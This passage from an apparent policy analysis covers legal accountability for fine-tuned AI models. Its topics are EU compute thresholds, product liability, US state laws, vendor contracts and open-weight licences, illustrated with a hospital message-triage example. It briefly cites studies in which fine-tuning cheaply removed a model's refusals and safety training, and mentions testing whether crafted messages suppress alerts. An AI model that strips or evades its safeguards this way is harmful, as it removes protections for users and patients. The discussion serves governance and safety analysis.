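### The one-third threshold

Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose *model*, a separate status that does not depend on how the model is used. Under the Commission's guidelines, this applies only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

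A common approximation shows how high this threshold is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For example, someone might take a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tune it on 100 million.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
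- Threshold: one-third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tuning is 50,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the adapter would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens. B's 8,000 patient messages, at perhaps 200 tokens each, total 1.6 million tokens, so training on them once would be about 3 million times below the threshold.

B may not know how much computation A used, since developers have to report that figure to regulators but not to modifiers. If a modifier can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines use one-third of a general threshold instead. That threshold is 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For this model, the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still nearly 7,000 times the computation used to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens.

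Under the European Commission's guidelines, even a company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

There is a good case for such a threshold. Anyone adapting a model can calculate how much computation the training will use, so they know in advance whether the rule applies. Training that uses a tiny fraction of the original computation rarely produces what anyone would call a new model. A low threshold would turn thousands of small companies and hobbyists into regulated providers, many of them unable to describe a model they did not build. The Commission also wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory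 burden.

But computation is a very poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Guo and colleagues removed most of an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples. Even at 300 tokens each, one pass through those examples would take less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold computation for a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Rewriting the system prompt or connecting the model to new tools would take no training computation. Conversely, training on trillions of tokens of Norwegian text might cross the threshold without making the model more dangerous.

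The threshold therefore identifies new models reasonably well but is bad at identifying newly unsafe ones. A rule aimed at safety would have to depend on test results. B has to test its model anyway, but testing would be a lot to ask of a student who fine-tunes a model at home. Lowering the threshold would not help the hospital much, because it would require B to document its training, not to count missed emergencies.

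### Compensation when a patient is hurt

A patient whose emergency message never reached a nurse gets no compensation from a fine, but may be able to claim it in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

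Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The relevant product safety law sets the threshold for a substantial modification. If it sets none, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. A finding under the AI Act that C had substantially modified B's system could therefore also expose C to claims from patients.

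The original manufacturer's control extends to modifications that it authorises or consents to. If A sold fine-tuning as a service and accepted B's training examples, A could remain liable alongside B. Courts have yet to decide whether a developer could also remain liable when its open-weight licence permits any modification. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published a fine-tuned model would therefore usually be protected from such claims, but a company that built that model into a commercial product would not.

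A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The defence is straightforward for someone who fits a new motor to a machine whose old brake is faulty. It is hard to use for a fine-tuned model because, as Wang and colleagues argue, nobody can split the model into the developer's share and the adapter's. B's best evidence would be its tests before and after fine-tuning. If A's model missed 7% of indirect descriptions of pain and B's version missed 6% of the same messages, B could at least argue that it had not introduced the weakness. B might still be liable for selling a triage system with a known fault.

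Records also matter because courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, though the company can rebut that presumption. The companies can't exclude their liability to the patient by contract. If several are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then divide it among themselves.

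California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. All four companies in the hospital's chain could come within that wording. The law does not determine which of them is at fault, and each may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that another party was partly to blame, as B might argue about A.

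### Colorado and federal law

Colorado went further than California in 2024 with a law that gave developers and deployers of high-risk AI separate duties to take reasonable care against discrimination. The original version required developers to give deployers information on a system's uses, limitations, training data and testing, and to warn known deployers within 90 days of learning about a risk of discrimination. Deployers had to manage the risks, assess the system's impact and tell people when AI was involved in an important decision about them.

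The original law also treated anyone as a developer if they deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. This test suits adapters better than one based on computation because it depends on the effect of the change. However, it would apply to the hospital only if the model treated some groups worse, for example by missing more emergencies among older patients. It would not cover a model that missed 4% of emergencies in every group.

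Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, partly to give themselves time to revise it. Companies should therefore check the current statute before relying on any of these duties.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. B and D should not build their arrangement around a state duty that might disappear. Writing the same duty into their contract would protect them if it did.

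### Regulate adapters, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues set out three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications. They focus on the EU and UK, and on companies that modify models rather than those that use them unchanged.

The most direct option is to regulate adapters, the people and organisations that modify a model. A government could require them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. This places the duty on whoever made the change, and it works even if the developer's safeguards fail. But adapters range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, so no single set of rules would suit them all, and compliance costs would burden the smallest most. Some also lack the access or information needed to find the risks. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit the rules to adapters that can raise risk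 to an unacceptable level.

Governments could instead require developers to reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by adding safeguards or restricting what customers may change. There are far fewer developers than modifiers, and most developers have the money and expertise to comply. But A cannot predict every use of its model, and a regulator with powers only over A could not act directly against a dangerous version made by B. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding useful modifications. For instance, A might ban all medical fine-tuning and leave hospitals with a general model that handles their messages worse.

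The third choice is to add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and *tort law*, the rules under which people sue for harm, after clarifying how tort law applies to adapters. This keeps regulation narrow and costs small companies the least. But it may be too weak, because companies can ignore guidance and lawsuits come after the injury. Patients also won't sue if they never learn that a model misread the message.

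Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both sides and making any rules for developers cover the risks of modification. They want governments to then watch the market and be ready to regulate some adapters directly. This order makes sense for the dangers that most concern the paper, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the original model's abilities largely determine the risk. It suits the hospital less well because A can't count missed emergencies at D, so rules for A alone would leave out the most important test.

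The EU's high-risk rules apply to adapters according to what their product is for, which could address the objection that there are too many adapters. B would have to meet the rules, but a hobbyist who fine-tuned the same model to write poetry would not. A would have to supply information, and B, which knows the patients, would do the testing.

It leaves one large gap. Suppose an adapter fine-tunes a general-purpose model, unintentionally removes most of its refusals, and offers it as an everyday assistant. The adapter would not have a model provider's duties, because the training falls far below the one-third threshold, or a high-risk provider's duties, because an everyday assistant is not a high-risk use. This would be true even if far more people used the assistant than B's system.

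The 2026 amendment closes this gap for one kind of harm. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may put on the EU market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The ban applies regardless of the system's purpose or how little computation was used to modify it. It does not apply if producing this material would require a significant technical modification, so a developer that released a well-protected model would not automatically be responsible if someone later removed its safeguards. The person who then put the modified version on the market could be violating the ban. Legislators could write similar rules for other specific harms if they can define the harm as clearly and a regulator can test for it.

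## Contracts, licences and models with open weights

Where no law requires an arrangement, a company keeps its promises mainly because breaking them would have consequences. A supplier can cut off a customer that breaks its rules. A contract can give one side the right to audit the other, or include an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. A court or arbitrator can award damages. Insurance works less directly. An insurer that must pay when a product injures someone has good reason to demand tests beforehand and charge careless companies more.

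Large developers' standard terms use several of these tools, but mostly to protect the developer or to settle disputes over copyright.

### What the standard terms require and promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must follow the company's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. They must also judge whether the model's replies suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer has broken its rules, it can suspend access without being liable for the consequences.

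In return, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. It supplies the service "as is" and does not promise accuracy. Apart from the indemnities, and as far as the law allows, neither side's liability can exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose adapter B paid developer A $40,000 a year under terms like these, and a court ordered B to pay $2 million to a patient whose stroke the model had missed. B could recover at most $40,000 from A for breach of contract or negligence, even if the base model caused the error. B might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses.

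The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, but in it OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That promise could matter for safety. If A gave the same warranty and its documentation stated that the model missed 1.5% of emergencies in a described test, B could try to hold A to that figure. The warranty also gives a developer a reason to leave such figures out of its documentation.

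OpenAI's customers can also request an independent audit report once a year, but the audit covers security controls rather than the model's behaviour. OpenAI agrees to notify them of any update that materially reduces the service's functionality. An update that made the model slightly worse at recognising strokes might not qualify.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that customers who use them in healthcare anyway are responsible for complying with the law. Such terms protect the developer but don't help a hospital find out how the model fails.

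Where a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, Microsoft's Product Terms require the customer to design its application so that people remain reasonably safe if the service fails. At hospital D, that would mean having nurses ready to take over. The customer, here B, must also cover Microsoft's costs if anyone sues over such a use, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent, and no liability cap applies.

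These terms set no limit on harmful errors and include no duty to warn customers about newly discovered faults in a model's behaviour. A large customer may be able to negotiate both, but B probably couldn't, and it would also have to accept later changes. Anthropic can change its terms 30 days after posting the new ones. Microsoft generally keeps the same terms for the length of a subscription, but its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records four revisions to its rules on responsible AI use between May and November. Safety commitments therefore belong in a separate signed document that neither side can change alone.

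Suspension is a powerful sanction, but it can be dangerous for a hospital. If A suspended B's access over a breach, D's patients would immediately lose the service. Microsoft's terms limit a suspension to what is reasonably necessary and normally require notice. An arrangement for the hospital could go further by letting A stop B from adding customers while D moved its patients' messages back to nurses.

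### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Microsoft has promised to defend customers against copyright claims and pay any judgment against them, because customers were worried about lawsuits. The promise covers businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, but it depends on what each customer does.

Suppose a newspaper sues a company because its writing assistant reproduced an article. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, the company would have to show that it had taken these steps:

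1. It included a system prompt telling the model to avoid infringing copyright.
2. It tested its product for reproduced content, dealt with any significant continuing problem and kept a report, which it must now give to Microsoft.
3. It switched on a filter that blocks protected text, and another that blocks attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

The Product Terms also require that the company has not interfered with the safety systems or used the text in a way that it should have known was likely to infringe. The company must also have had the right to use its inputs, including any data it used to customise the model. Fine-tuning therefore does not in itself end the protection. When Microsoft adds a safeguard for an existing product, customers normally have six months to adopt it.

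This design gives customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on and records in order, even without inspections. Similarly, OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant safety features.

However, a customer has to prove compliance only when it makes a claim, so it could discover during a lawsuit that an engineer had switched off the text filter two years earlier. Berry (2025), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, judged that few customers would meet the conditions and that complying with Microsoft's AI terms would probably cost them extra. If so, the promise will change customers' behaviour only when they believe they can qualify.

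### The same design for missed emergencies

A could promise to pay part of any claim from a patient whose emergency the model missed, as long as B had taken agreed precautions. Microsoft's conditions would be fairly easy to adapt to this case.

| Condition for copyright protection | Possible condition for the hospital's model |
|---|---|
| A system prompt against infringement | A system prompt telling the model to forward any possible emergency |
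| Required filters switched on | Nurse alerts switched on, and only approved settings in use |
| Tests for reproduced content, with a report | Tests for missed emergencies on every version, with a report |
| The right to use the fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning data with labels that nurses have checked |
| Six months to adopt new safeguards | The same for routine changes, but days for a dangerous fault |
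| Proof of compliance after a claim | Proof of compliance before each release |

The last row matters most because compensation can't undo a patient's death, though it can largely make up for copying a newspaper's article. Someone therefore has to check the precautions before patients use the model.

The indemnity should also depend on B testing honestly and acting on the results, rather than on a perfect record. If one bad result ended the protection, B would have a reason to run small tests or none. Microsoft's condition avoids this because a customer that finds reproduced content can deal with it and stay protected.

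A would still take on a risk it can't fully control. Whether a missed alert injures a patient depends partly on D's staffing and on whether the patient also phones for help. A might therefore cover only half of each claim, up to a fixed amount, and only for the use B described. Sharing the cost would also leave B with a reason to be careful.

A's reason for offering such an indemnity is less clear. Microsoft had many business customers who worried about copyright, but a developer can instead tell hospitals that its model is not for medical use. A compulsory indemnity could encourage the overly restrictive terms that Williams and colleagues warn about.

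An insurer could offer B much the same bargain without A's involvement. B would pay a premium, and the insurer would require the tests and records in the table. To set the premium, the insurer would need to estimate how often and how badly such models fail, so it would value B's test results and several hospitals' counts of missed emergencies. This would work equally well if B had downloaded the model from a website and never dealt with A.

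### Terms that reach beyond the host

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, but it can give rights to someone else. Microsoft sells access to models from several other developers through its cloud service. Under Microsoft's model-specific terms, xAI, Meta and the image-model company Black Forest Labs are *third-party beneficiaries*, which means they can enforce certain terms directly against Microsoft's customers.

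Black Forest Labs requires those customers to filter the model's outputs or review them for unlawful content, and to monitor their own users for abuse. They must bind those users to terms that protect Black Forest Labs equally well, and cut off anyone who breaks them. They must also cover the company's costs if someone sues over their fine-tuning.

These duties extend beyond the accountability horizon, because Black Forest Labs can enforce them against companies it has never dealt with. But it would struggle to learn of a breach, because Microsoft does not give the developers of these models access to customers' prompts, outputs or training data. It would have to rely on complaints or on results that become public.

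The same legal device could protect parties further down the chain. If B's contract with host C named D as a beneficiary, D could enforce C's promise to run only approved versions, even though D bought the service from B, not C.

Contracts can also hinder testing. Mistral's terms on the same service forbid customers to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its models. B could count missed emergencies without much worry, but it might hesitate to test whether a strangely worded message can stop the model from alerting a nurse. An arrangement should expressly permit safety tests like this.

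### Licences for models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model with open weights may have no customer to make an agreement with. An operator can download the model without giving its name, or get it from someone who has already changed it. The developer then has no account to suspend or fees to refund, and it cannot request test results from an operator it doesn't know about.

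Developers instead publish a *licence*, which sets out what anyone may do with the model, and sometimes a *usage policy*, which lists forbidden uses. Some put the policy inside a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama. Others publish it separately alongside a standard open-source licence.

Of the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined, only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy. Most of these (17.8% of the 500) had custom licences that included use rules. The rest (3.4% of the 500) were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose.

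The permissive group includes Alibaba's Qwen family, which accounts for 19.2% of the models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because the model cards and licences don't mention it. Someone adapting a Qwen model could read everything on the download page without learning that the policy exists.

Even if everyone read and obeyed a policy, it would do little to protect the hospital's patients. The five policies that Chae and colleagues compare mainly forbid certain uses, such as breaking the law, deceiving people or causing harm. Llama 4's policy also forbids operators from hiding a system's known dangers from its users, which is closer to a safety duty. But B could comply by never testing its model, since it would then know of no dangers.

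### Why usage policies are hard to enforce

Chae and colleagues identify weak notice as one problem. A permissive licence can take effect without people's agreement because it only gives them permission, but a usage policy restricts them, so the developer generally has to show that they agreed to it or at least had fair notice. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a policy that the model card doesn't mention is weaker still.

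The licence may also contradict the policy. If A released its model under Apache 2.0 and separately banned its use for urgent medical decisions, B could answer that the licence permitted that use. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often prevail. Choosing another standard licence would not solve this, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, rejects any that exclude fields of use.

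Open-source licences also rest on copyright, and model weights may not qualify for it. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program calculates the weights. No court has settled the matter. If weights have no copyright, B might not need A's permission to use them, and A would have to show that B had agreed to a contract.

Developers who use custom licences often require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the same restrictions. If one person fails to do so, later users may never learn of the terms. Suppose a volunteer compresses A's model and uploads the result without A's licence, and B fine-tunes that copy. B may have broken no promise, because nobody told it about the terms. Licences can also conflict when someone merges models. The GPL, a widely used software licence, bars people who share modified versions from adding restrictions, so someone sharing a merged model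 under the GPL could not also impose the use rules from another model's licence.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 with a usage policy attached. They also suggest that repositories, the websites where people share models, could automatically copy licence and safety information to every new version. The revised licence would remove the contradiction and make the rules easier to find. Automatic copying would help with the volunteer's upload, provided the volunteer named the base model.

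Neither idea would let a developer see who is breaking the terms, and suing someone in another country may cost more than it is worth. If an investigator traced a patient's death to B's model, A might use the licence to show that B had broken its terms. That would help A defend itself, but it would not have prevented the death.

### Repositories and hosts as substitutes

Chae and colleagues reply that enforcement doesn't have to depend on courts. Repositories could require people to acknowledge the safety information and accept the terms before downloading a model. They could also let users report misuse, give well-documented models a badge or rank them higher in search results, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

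An acceptance screen would largely solve the problem of notice. If it also asked for a contact address, A would know whom to warn about a fault. But it would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere. User reports also suit some harms much better than others. People can recognise a model that produces fake sexual images by its output, but nobody browsing a repository could tell that B's model misses 4% of emergencies.

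Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose stricter control over who can obtain a model. Independent bodies would sort AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose. Anyone could download the least capable systems anonymously. Systems in the middle tier might require registration, and developers could not publish the weights of systems in the most capable tier.

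Toh and Jain argue that developers who publish a model's weights give up every means of intervening later. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Their argument is strong for models that could help someone carry out a serious attack, but it has less bearing on the hospital, because a modest general-purpose model would probably fall in the lower part of the middle tier, where Toh and Jain accept open weights with licence restrictions. Even with those restrictions, A might never hear of B.

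A host is better placed, because it knows its customers even when the developer does not. On Microsoft's service, customers can adjust how strict the content filters are, but they need approval to turn any off. C could similarly refuse to serve a model that sorts patients' messages until B provided a test report.

Requiring a host's approval can exclude small companies, though. Microsoft accepts requests to turn off filters only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. If a filter blocked patients' messages about self-harm and adjusting it didn't help, a small adapter might have no way to turn it off. B could also avoid a host's rules by running the model on its own computers.

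### Approval by the buyer

B would find it harder to avoid requirements set by its customers. A national health service could refuse to buy any message-sorting model without an approved test report, whether the adapter got the base model under contract or from a website. A medical regulator could impose the same requirement on every hospital's supplier. Neither would need A's agreement, much as a nuclear plant can test and approve an ordinary commercial part without its maker's help.

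This also reduces the imbalance in bargaining power. B needs hospitals as customers, so a health service that buys for hundreds of them can set terms that B has to accept. The health service may also be large enough to obtain commitments from A.

The approval should be based on tests that B can run alone. A developer can supply such tests to companies it has no contract with, as Moonshot does with its public tests for hosts. But Moonshot's tests check whether a host reproduces a model correctly, so the health service would need its own test for missed emergencies.

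### What small adapters would pay, and what open release is worth

Testing could be expensive for a small adapter. In B's original training data, 400 of 8,000 messages described emergencies. At that rate, nurses would have to read about 22,800 messages to find the 1,140 emergencies in B's release test. At half a minute per message, that would take 190 hours. A large company could easily afford this, but a volunteer who adapts a model for a regional language could not.

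A shared test would reduce the cost considerably, because nurses would label the messages only once for all adapters. The health service could pay for the test and let small adapters use it free. It should require the test only for uses where a failure could seriously hurt someone.

Chae and colleagues consider the related worry that licence rules will discourage research. They reply that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and that disclosure places little burden on researchers. Their argument is persuasive for a standard policy, but if every developer writes its own, a researcher who compares 20 models might have to interpret 20 sets of restrictions.

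Open release has benefits that a contract with a developer can't easily provide. Toh and Jain list private use on local computers, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. For the hospital, open weights would let B keep patients' messages away from A. Outside researchers could also examine the base model without asking A's permission.

B would also lose less than it might expect by giving up a contract. Standard terms would give it protection against some copyright claims and usually some notice before a model was withdrawn, but no promise about missed emergencies. For a use like the hospital's, accountability could therefore be clearer with an open-weight model that the buyer has approved than with a model covered only by a standard contract. The case for restricting open weights is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because someone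 planning to use a model in an attack will not submit it for approval.
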